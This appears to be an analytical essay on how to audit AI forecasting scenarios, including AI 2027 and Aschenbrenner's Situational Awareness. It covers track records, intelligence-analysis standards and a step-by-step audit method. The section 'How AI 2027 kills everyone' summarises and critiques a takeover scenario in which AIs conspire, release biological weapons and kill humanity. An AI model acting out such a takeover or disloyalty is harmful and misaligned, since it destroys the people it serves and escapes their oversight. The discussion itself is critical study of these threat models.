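Gary Marcus reports a better record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he says that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true, including that AI agents would remain unreliable. His first new prediction is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubts that many people would publicly disagree. A high hit rate on predictions that most people already accept is weak evidence of forecasting skill, so a second score for difficulty, like Spicer's, would help here too. Marcus did worse on a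 harder question. According to Todd, he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that anticipated AI's recent progress in mathematics.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks sets a good example for both sides. In 2018 he made predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them in public every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what surprised him and what he missed.

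### Where scenarios go wrong

AI 2027, like Kokotajlo's first scenario, is weak on politics and institutions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds its technical forecasts roughly on track, but points out that it had China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. A commenter on *How did Leo do?* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, names the US–China race as a possible exception to that scenario's good record. All three scenarios may therefore share this weakness, but two of them aren't independent, because Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote both.

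Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can predict AI's abilities by extending a trend on a graph, but they have no such trend for how voters will react to an AI accident or who will influence the president. This is a problem for long scenarios, because politics influences events more as AI becomes more important. Forecasters who were accurate when few politicians cared about AI may be less accurate once most do.

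**Speed of adoption.** Scenario writers have a reputation for expecting people to adopt new technology too quickly, and many past technologies did spread slowly. Brooks recalls first hearing a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and that the idea seemed practical to most people only after an American competition in 2007. Software can be slow to spread too. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and Microsoft adopted Linux, its free descendant, only in 2012.

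But recent AI scenarios have mostly underestimated use and revenue. Kokotajlo expected too few chatbot users, and AI 2027's revenue figures were too low. Effects on the whole economy have been slow, as most forecasters expected. The common mistake is to treat use, revenue and economic effects as one thing. A company can pay for AI, and its staff can use it every day, long before the company reorganises its work so that fewer people can do more.

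In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander considers how long it will take to get from the first AI that could do 90% of office jobs to AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. By comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. A scenario should include a delay like this, with a range, instead of assuming that a capable AI immediately does the work.

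**Physical bottlenecks.** Kokotajlo expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. Spicer found that seven had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips suitable for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that AI optimists generally underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo called this a myth and pointed out how quickly people had started using chatbots.

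His answer doesn't address Collier's question, which was about building things, because chatbots run on machines that mostly already exist. But he is right that chip factories were almost the only physical prediction he made, so they can't establish a general bias. There is only one clear case of this failure in AI scenarios, though Brooks's examples suggest that it is common for other technologies.

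A scenario that describes only one route to an outcome can be right about the outcome and wrong about the route. Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI agents, but wrongly expected companies to create them by combining language models with game-playing AI. His story also had assistants playing video games with their users, which he later realised would cost a lot to run and bring in little revenue. He said he should have done a rough calculation.

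Marcus also complains that AI 2027 describes one path without saying how likely the others are. Forecasters who expect slow progress have the same problem. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong quotes a review of Bio Anchors, an influential older forecast by Ajeya Cotra. According to the review, her predictions about spending and the price of computing power were good, but she estimated how fast algorithms improve mainly from one paper on a single image recognition task. She assumed about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. After five years, 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient.

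Lunt's list also depends largely on one idea, that language models will level off. If that idea is wrong, many of his predictions fail together. This pattern appears in several cases and on both sides of the debate.

### How AI 2027 kills everyone

Scenario writers may also describe the last and most dramatic stage in much less detail than the earlier ones. Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, makes this complaint about stories of human extinction in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, with AI 2027 as the main example. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but objects that authors spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing.

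AI 2027's race ending describes the killing in three sentences, which *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes in full. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains.

Kaveh's main objections are that moving enough material around the world to build a civilisation of machines takes a long time, however clever the planner is, and that someone would notice the preparations for a coordinated attack on every continent. A plan in the physical world can fail because a shipment is late, but he thinks the scenario treats the world like a game of chess, where a better player always finds a way to win and nobody has to say in advance how.

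The strongest reply is that the AI in AI 2027 doesn't have to do most of this in secret. By 2030 it has the American government's trust and a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and its factories spread openly. It also has more than two years between superintelligence and the attack to build supply chains. An AI that already runs laboratories for its owners would find it much easier to hide a weapon in one than a terrorist group would. In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo also cites grass and rabbits, which reproduce in weeks, as evidence of how fast physical growth can be.

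This answers the charge that the plan is impossible, but it mostly doesn't give the explanation Kaveh demands. Grass shows that fast growth is possible, but not that AI could design machines that grow as fast and build enough of them by 2030. Kaveh also asks why an AI would want to kill everyone. In the scenario, people are in the way of the AI's expansion, which gives it a motive to take their land but not obviously to kill them all.

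Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, disputes a different step, the biological attack. He argues that it is far from certain to work, because a world with such powerful AI would also have much better defences. A defender of the scenario could answer that the best defensive AIs are part of the conspiracy. Everyone's death would then depend on no powerful AI staying loyal to people, and this critical assumption deserves more space in the scenario than the chemical spray.

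The ending needs an argument for its critical steps, with a rough estimate of how long the factories would take to build and a probability that the attack fails. A longer description of the attack would not have fixed this, and the Linda experiments suggest it might only have made the attack seem more likely. Writers also know less about 2030 than about 2026, so a short description of 2030 can be more honest than a long one. A reader could also accept that people lose control of AI and still doubt that everyone dies, so the scenario could give the two outcomes separate probabilities.

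So far, the evidence that scenarios neglect their last stage comes mainly from AI 2027. Kaveh says the problem is general but bases his case on one story. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also calls for closer study of how a catastrophe would happen, but it doesn't count how many scenarios omit this.

### Why a good start doesn't prove the ending

When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, should raise her trust in AI 2027, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He gave a good reason for this caution: AI 2027 covers fewer years but contains more technological changes, including new kinds of AI model and the intelligence explosion itself. The earlier scenario has nothing comparable, so its accuracy doesn't show whether he is good at predicting such changes.

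A correct prediction supports a theory only if rival theories made it less likely. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion soon after AI automates coding, and benchmark scores then rise quickly. Someone who believes in the explosion might have given that rise a 70% chance, and someone who expects gradual change 60%. The reader's estimate should then go from 20% to only about 23%.

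Evidence about the mechanism itself should change a forecast more than another record score does. Suppose AI really has doubled the speed of a company's research, and the chance of seeing this was 80% if an explosion is coming but only 30% if it isn't. The same reader should now raise their probability of an explosion from 23% to 44%. METR's report therefore matters more than another record score, and the data missing from it matter too, because most of that increase would disappear if the speed-up turned out to be an artefact of the tests.

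Even a confirmed speed-up in AI research would test only one step of the scenario. It wouldn't show that research keeps accelerating after people stop contributing, that the resulting AIs have dangerous goals, or that they could defeat everyone who tried to stop them. Kokotajlo and Lifland can score AI 2027's benchmark predictions every few months, but no result from 2025 or 2026 is direct evidence of what Agent-4, the scenario's fictional AI, would do in the situation described there.

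## How is a scenario audited, step by step?

An audit checks a document's claims, methods and sources, and the interests behind it, against stated standards. titotal audited two computer models used for AI 2027, but a scenario also contains definitions, political guesses and recommendations that nobody can test by running code. Intelligence agencies, psychologists and forecasting researchers have developed tools for checking those parts.

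### Standards from intelligence analysis

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. National Intelligence University lists it among the estimates that used terms for confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to demand better checks in 2004. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responded in 2007 with a directive, ICD 203.

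The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, tells analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, and to use all available sources. It adds nine standards for the analysis itself, and several of them suit AI scenarios well. Analysts must:

- describe how good their sources are, including their age and possible bias
- separate information from assumptions, and explain what happens to the conclusion if an assumption that holds it up is wrong
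- assess plausible alternatives, especially when forecasting trends
- name the signs that would change their minds
- explain how a judgement differs from their earlier ones
- make difficult judgements even when they might be wrong.

The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words. "Likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. In the IPCC's guidance, "likely" starts at 66%, so an event with a 60% chance is "likely" under the directive but not under the IPCC's guidance. The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely," because readers confuse the two.

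Analysts often use a key assumptions check to find weak points. They write down their conclusion and list every premise it needs, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions, then keep only those the conclusion depends on. American planners could have made more use of this check before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They assumed that Iraqi institutions and infrastructure would keep working after the government fell, but both stopped working when it fell.

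The other exercise is the premortem, developed by the psychologist Gary Klein. A leader tells the team that its plan has failed badly, and everyone writes down possible reasons before anyone speaks. In one military project, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. A reader can do the same alone with a scenario by supposing that it is 2030 and hardly any of it has happened, then writing down possible reasons.

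The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* cites a 1989 study to claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins's *The premortem* points out that people in the study produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers didn't assess whether those reasons were good.

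Two later experiments described by Collins are more encouraging. In one, 178 students judged a plan for a swine flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks. After a premortem, confidence also recovered most once students had thought of solutions, which may not be a good sign. In the other, teams of experienced managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges rated more of the risks as both creative and plausible when teams used a premortem than when they used ordinary brainstorming. Neither experiment involved a forecast several years ahead.

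The same caution applies to structured methods in general. Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies had greatly increased their use of such methods but had hardly tested them. In one study, structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. Some academic studies found that appointing a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already held. In a small sample, reports that used structured methods considered a broader range of outcomes. But Artner and colleagues warn that the methods are unlikely to help if analysts treat them as a formality.

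### A scheme for AI predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, designed a scheme for AI in particular. It sorts predictions into four types:

- timelines, such as a date for human-level AI
- scenarios, which here means claims that one thing will follow if another happens
- plans, which claim that a certain method will achieve a goal
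- general claims about AI, such as that it is impossible or naturally dangerous.

The auditor then asks what supports the prediction. The support might be a model of causes, a trend without a known cause, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or someone's judgement.

The next step is to restate the prediction as a claim that could prove false. The restated claim is often weaker than the original. For example, one argument holds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible situation. This doesn't rule out superintelligence, because an AI could still outperform people in every situation they ever face.

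Trends are hard to check because their assumptions are unstated. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would have survived most changes if technological civilisation had continued, though it may have needed a free market. They are less impressed by a model that predicts the next economic revolution from the dates of farming and industry. With a different climate or less coal in Europe, those dates could have been very different.

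They also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes reliably from more money and work, and people can predict it fairly well. Insight needs a new idea, and nobody knows when that will come. A forecast that treats an insight problem as grind will give far too narrow a range.

Their history of AI predictions shows that a well-supported claim can still be false, so an audit can only judge how well an author has supported it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found AI research, expected ten people to make significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in one summer. The organisers were leading experts, several had built working systems, and they had divided the problem sensibly. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field in a paper that compared it to alchemy. Any reasonable audit at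 the time would have rated the Dartmouth proposal higher, but Dreyfus was right about much more.

### The audit of the climate forecasts

An auditor can also misuse a checklist. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong of the AI scheme) used a list of 140 principles for good forecasting, such as disclosing all methods. In *Global Warming Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts* (2007), he and Kesten Green applied the list to the IPCC's forecasts of global temperature. They reported that they had enough information to judge 89 of the principles and that the IPCC had violated 72 of those (81%).

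This score looks more objective than it is. Green and Armstrong lacked the information to judge the other 51 principles, so the IPCC could have violated anywhere from 51% to 88% of the full list. Their later paper, *Research on forecasting for the manmade global warming alarm* (2011), obscures this by calling the 89 they did judge the "relevant" principles. The score also gives every principle the same weight, although Green and Armstrong considered some violations critical on their own. They had invited other experts to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so when they published.

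Green and Armstrong's conclusion that claims of warming "have no more credence than saying that it will get colder" was a much bigger problem. Carbon dioxide would still trap heat even if the IPCC had broken all 140 principles. They relied on research showing that experts forecast badly in complex and uncertain situations. That research is a good reason to distrust an expert's hunch, but climate models calculate much of their result from physical laws. The models still involve judgement, so an audit of how scientists choose their inputs would be useful, but it couldn't show that warming and cooling are equally likely.

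Climate scientists objected quickly. Gavin (2007) responded the same month on the blog RealClimate, in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*. One reader thought he was objecting to how Green and Armstrong had applied their method to the IPCC, not to forecasting methods as such. The distinction matters because disclosing methods is a good principle, whoever recommends it.

The two auditors weren't neutral either. The 2011 paper calls their opponents "alarmists" and argues that there is no scientific basis for regulation. They also had their own forecast. In a 2010 letter quoted in DeSmog's critical profile, *Scott Armstrong*, Armstrong says that their model follows the principles and predicts no change in global temperatures. The world has clearly warmed since then, so their forecast was wrong despite passing their checklist, while the forecast that failed it was right about the direction.

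### A combined procedure

The following ten steps combine these tools with the tests that critics have used on AI scenarios:

1. **Identify the kind of document.** Decide whether each main part predicts, explores or recommends.
2. **Extract the dated claims.** Choose the claims the thesis needs, not the ones that are easiest to attack. Rewrite each one so that an outsider could settle it, and keep the original wording next to it.
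3. **Mark the critical assumptions.** For each assumption, ask what would be left of the conclusion if it were false.
4. **Define the terms.** If the author doesn't define a term, write down the most reasonable meaning and the strictest one, and check whether the claim survives both.
5. **Estimate probabilities.** Give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and look for a common cause that could make several fail together.
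6. **Vary the key inputs.** Change one number at a time, within a range that the author would accept, and see how far the result moves.
7. **Trace the main citations.** Open the source behind each critical assumption and check that it supports the claim in the form the author uses.
8. **Write the best rival scenario.** Start from the same facts and reach a different ending in a way that its supporters would accept. A premortem is a good way to begin. Then list the events that the two stories predict differently.
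9. **Check critics and interests.** Find the best outside objection and the author's answer to it, and ask who gains if people believe the scenario.
10. **Score what has already happened.** Use the wording from the second step, and leave a claim open if its deadline hasn't passed.

The author's interests come near the end of the audit because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, people's opinion of an author affects their opinion of a prediction. They suggest imagining that someone else had written it, such as the investor Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury. If the prediction then seems more or less convincing, the reader's opinion of the author has been influencing their judgment.

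Before starting, auditors should write down what they expect to find and what they would gain from finding it. If possible, someone with the opposite view should rate some of the same claims. The predictor shouldn't do the scoring alone. Volunteers who checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions found many of them surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

Finally, the audit shouldn't end in a percentage, because a scenario can pass nine steps and still fail completely because of one assumption in the tenth. Nobody has tested whether following these steps makes people judge scenarios more accurately, so the main benefit of the steps is that someone who disagrees with the result can find where the disagreement begins.

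### What Situational Awareness claims

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a good test case because some of its deadlines have passed and others are close. Most of the essay extends trends in AI to 2027 and predicts the investment, power stations and government response that would follow, but it also makes recommendations. It predicts that the American government will take charge of a project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028, and argues that no start-up could handle superintelligence, so the prediction also works as an argument for what the government should do.

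The central claim needs rewriting before anyone can score it. According to the abstract of a talk in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". ICD 203 has no probability for "plausible", and the word could fit a 10% or a 60% chance. If AGI doesn't arrive, the author can reply that it was still plausible. "By 2027" could also mean by the start or the end of that year. A fair auditor would choose the end, since the essay's reasoning doesn't depend on the exact month.

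Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes a more useful version, in which models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. This version at least describes a job, but it doesn't specify whether AI must do all of it or most of it. Anthropic's ratings of its own research showed that such a choice can make a large difference.

### The calculation behind 2027

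Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He expects the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Together, the two trends multiply to a factor of about ten a year.

According to the abstract, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). Four more years at the same pace would multiply effective computing power by about 10,000 and should bring another jump of the same size by 2027. The essay adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", or removing limits that keep a model from using its abilities. The main example is turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer and work on longer projects.

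A simplified version of this calculation allows a sensitivity test. It starts with GPT-4's release in March 2023 and assumes the next jump needs four orders of magnitude. It leaves out unhobbling because nobody has a reliable number for it.

| Input changed | Date of the next jump |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2027 |
| Both trends grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5 | Early 2028 |
| Both trends grow by 0.3 | Late 2029 |
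| Computing power stops growing at the end of 2025 | Mid-2028 |
| The jump needs six orders of magnitude instead of four | Early 2029 |
| The jump needs six, and both trends grow by 0.3 | Early 2033 |

This calculation is much less sensitive to its assumptions than the superexponential curve in AI 2027's model. No single change in the table moves the date by more than about three years, and the date reaches 2033 only when two pessimistic changes are combined.

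But the table tests only when the next jump arrives, and the critical assumption is that 10,000 times as much effective computing power will take models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an AI researcher. The essay supports this mainly by comparing models to children growing up. Nobody measured GPT-4's "age", and a model can know more law than any teenager and still lose track of a task that a teenager could finish. The Dartmouth organisers made a similar mistake, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the organisers' failure that describing AI in human terms is a very poor guide to how much work remains.

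The forecast is stronger where progress depends on grind than where it depends on insight. Buying more chips is mostly grind, and so is much of the work on algorithms, where thousands of small improvements add up to a steady trend. Unhobbling is harder to classify. Some of it, such as giving models tools, was already under way in 2024. But if a model working as an AI researcher needs to learn on the job for months, someone may have to invent a way for it to do that.

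Axios reports the essay's advice to "trust the trendlines" because they have been right before. The test of imagining a different history suggests that some trendlines deserve more trust than others. Growth in computing power, for example, depends on investors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run costs $100 million, computing power for the largest run grows 3.2-fold a year, and each calculation gets 30% cheaper every year. The cost of the largest run then rises about 2.2-fold a year and reaches $100 billion in a little under nine years. If ChatGPT had failed to attract users, few companies would have paid for even the first few years of that growth. Trusting this trend therefore means assuming that each generation of AI will earn enough to pay for the next.

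### The sources and the best rival

The essay's sources vary in quality. Its figures for computing power draw on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, and other researchers can check them. Its revenue figures come from press reports about private companies. Much of the rest depends on Aschenbrenner's access to people in the industry. He opens with "you can see the future first in San Francisco" and then describes how the talk there had moved from $10 billion computing clusters to $1 trillion ones.

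This is evidence of what people were planning, not of what they would build. The essay says that the plans were gaining another zero every six months. At that rate they would have reached $100 trillion a year later, which is close to the annual output of the world economy. The sentence describes the mood in 2024, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast.

A good rival scenario accepts nearly all of the essay's trends. In it, companies keep buying chips, algorithms keep improving, agents become common and revenue grows quickly. But AI gets better mainly at tasks whose results a computer can check. People still choose the research questions, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and wait for large training runs to finish. By the end of 2027, AI leads half of the work at the top companies, and it takes another ten years to lead the rest. The government regulates the companies without taking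 over their research.

This rival story shares most of the essay's predictions about chips, money and electricity. If those come true, they show that the author understands the industry, but they barely help us decide between the two stories. To tell them apart, we need to see how much research AI can do without people and whether progress speeds up as a result.

The shared predictions also depend on one another, since revenue attracts investment, which pays for chips, which need electricity. Getting all four right would therefore be closer to one success than to four independent ones.

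### The claims compared with events

The table compares eight claims from the essay with what had happened by late 2026.

| Claim | Type | Support in the essay | Outcome by late 2026 | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do an AI researcher's or engineer's work by 2027 | Forecast without a probability | Two trends and a comparison with school ages | Open; AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own estimate | Whether AI can do the rest, and how much of the job it must do |
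| Training uses about 3.2 times as much computing power each year | Trend | Estimates for past models | Mixed | Whether larger training runs follow |
| Algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year | Trend | Estimates for past models | About right | Different methods give different rates |
| Chatbots become agents | Forecast | Argument that models have unused abilities | Right | How reliable agents are on long projects |
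| A large technology company has AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Simple extrapolation | OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months | Probably late | How much Google and Microsoft earn from AI |
| Companies invest trillions of dollars by the end of the decade | Forecast | Companies' plans and growing revenue | Open; construction is under way | Whether revenue can pay for it |
| American electricity production grows by tens of percent by the end of the decade | Forecast | The needs of planned data centres | Open | How fast companies can build power stations and connect them |
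| The government leads an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Forecast and recommendation | Argument from national security | Open; private companies still lead | How much government control would count |

The result for computing power depends on what the auditor measures. The supply of chips grew quickly, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess is that, a year after GPT-4.5's release, no training run had used far more computing power than GPT-4.5's did. Under a trend of 3.2-fold growth, one would have. Companies may have had good reasons to use their chips for other kinds of training or for serving customers, but the essay's calculation is about training.

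The trend in algorithms has held up better. The rate in the review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast is 200% a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly the essay's figure. Kwa's model used a faster rate, so the match is less precise than it looks.

The revenue claim shows why it's worth keeping an author's reasoning next to the prediction. The essay started with reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Doubling every six months from there gives $64 billion in August 2026. By September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, so the trend closely matched the leading company's revenue, although the leader was no longer OpenAI. The essay predicted the $100 billion milestone too early because it rounded the next step up to $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion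 in July 2026, but neither had reached it alone. The milestone was meant for companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of their business.

The electricity claim will be easier to settle. "Tens of percent" should mean at least 20%. To grow that much from mid-2024 to the end of 2029, production must rise about 3.4% a year, in a country where it had barely grown since the mid-2000s. Anyone can compare this rate with the official statistics each year.

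The most important claim is still unresolved, but METR's report on Anthropic has shifted the evidence in its favour. "Strikingly plausible" was and still is a reasonable description. However, an essay that only calls something plausible doesn't deserve full credit if it happens.

### The critics, the defence and the author's interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared ten months after the essay, makes the best published case against its reasoning. It argues that AI needs slow feedback from the real world. If that is right, the essay's two trends can continue for years without producing an AI researcher. The objection is strong because it attacks the step the essay supports least. But it is weaker for AI research than for medicine or law, because much AI research takes place on computers, where feedback is fast.

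A defender of the essay would say that Aschenbrenner named the trends he relied on, gave a rate for each and did a calculation anyone can repeat. The rates we can check were mostly close, at a time when forecasters generally underestimated AI progress. Nobody had a tested theory of how computing power turns into ability, so extending the trend was at least better than assuming it would stop. A critic who accepts the trends but doubts the conclusion should have to say which part of a researcher's job AI won't learn, and why.

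This is a good argument for taking 2027 seriously, but it doesn't justify advice as confident as the essay's "you should never bet against deep learning". A method can succeed for ten years and still fail at the next task, as the Dartmouth organisers learned.

The author has interests besides his fund that call for some caution. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024, in his telling because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document. He therefore had inside knowledge, and he may also have had a grievance. Neither affects the calculation, which readers can check themselves. They matter more for the claims about boardroom plans and secret talks over power contracts, where readers have to take his word. Axios called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations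 in Silicon Valley, but those conversations took place within a fairly small circle.

The audit therefore justifies trusting some parts of the essay more than others. A company planning data centres in 2024 would have been wise to use the essay's trends. Someone deciding whether to save for retirement shouldn't have relied on its date for AGI, and a government shouldn't accept its argument for a state project just because it was right about revenue.

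### An audit in thirty minutes

Few readers will do all of this for every scenario. A shorter version can still catch some serious problems:

1. **Five minutes:** Read the introduction and the conclusion. Write down the main claim, its date and its probability, or note that it has none.
2. **Five minutes:** Find the assumption that the claim most depends on, and ask what would happen if it were false.
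3. **Five minutes:** Open the source for that assumption and look for the sentence that supports it.
4. **Five minutes:** Sketch a different ending that starts from the same facts.
5. **Five minutes:** Search for the best critic and see whether the author has replied.
6. **Five minutes:** Check who pays the author and whether any of the predictions have come due.

This would probably be enough for a reader to notice that *Situational Awareness* gives no probability for "plausible", that its conclusion depends on the comparison with school ages, and that its author runs a fund. For AI 2027, it would reveal the difference between the modal year and the medians, at least in versions that include the authors' added note.

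The short version would miss anything that requires running a model. Nobody would have found AI 2027's programming error or the 45-month limit in half an hour. It would also miss patterns that appear only across many sources, such as an author slightly overstating the research in one citation after another. Because it checks only one assumption, it depends on the reader choosing the right one. A confident author tends to discuss the assumptions that are easy to defend, so the one that matters most may not be in the introduction.

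A reader therefore learns less from finding no problem in thirty minutes than from finding a serious one. A thirty-minute check may be enough to decide whether a scenario is worth discussing with friends. Anyone who plans to change careers, invest money or write a law because of the scenario should do the full audit, or find one by someone who wanted the opposite result.
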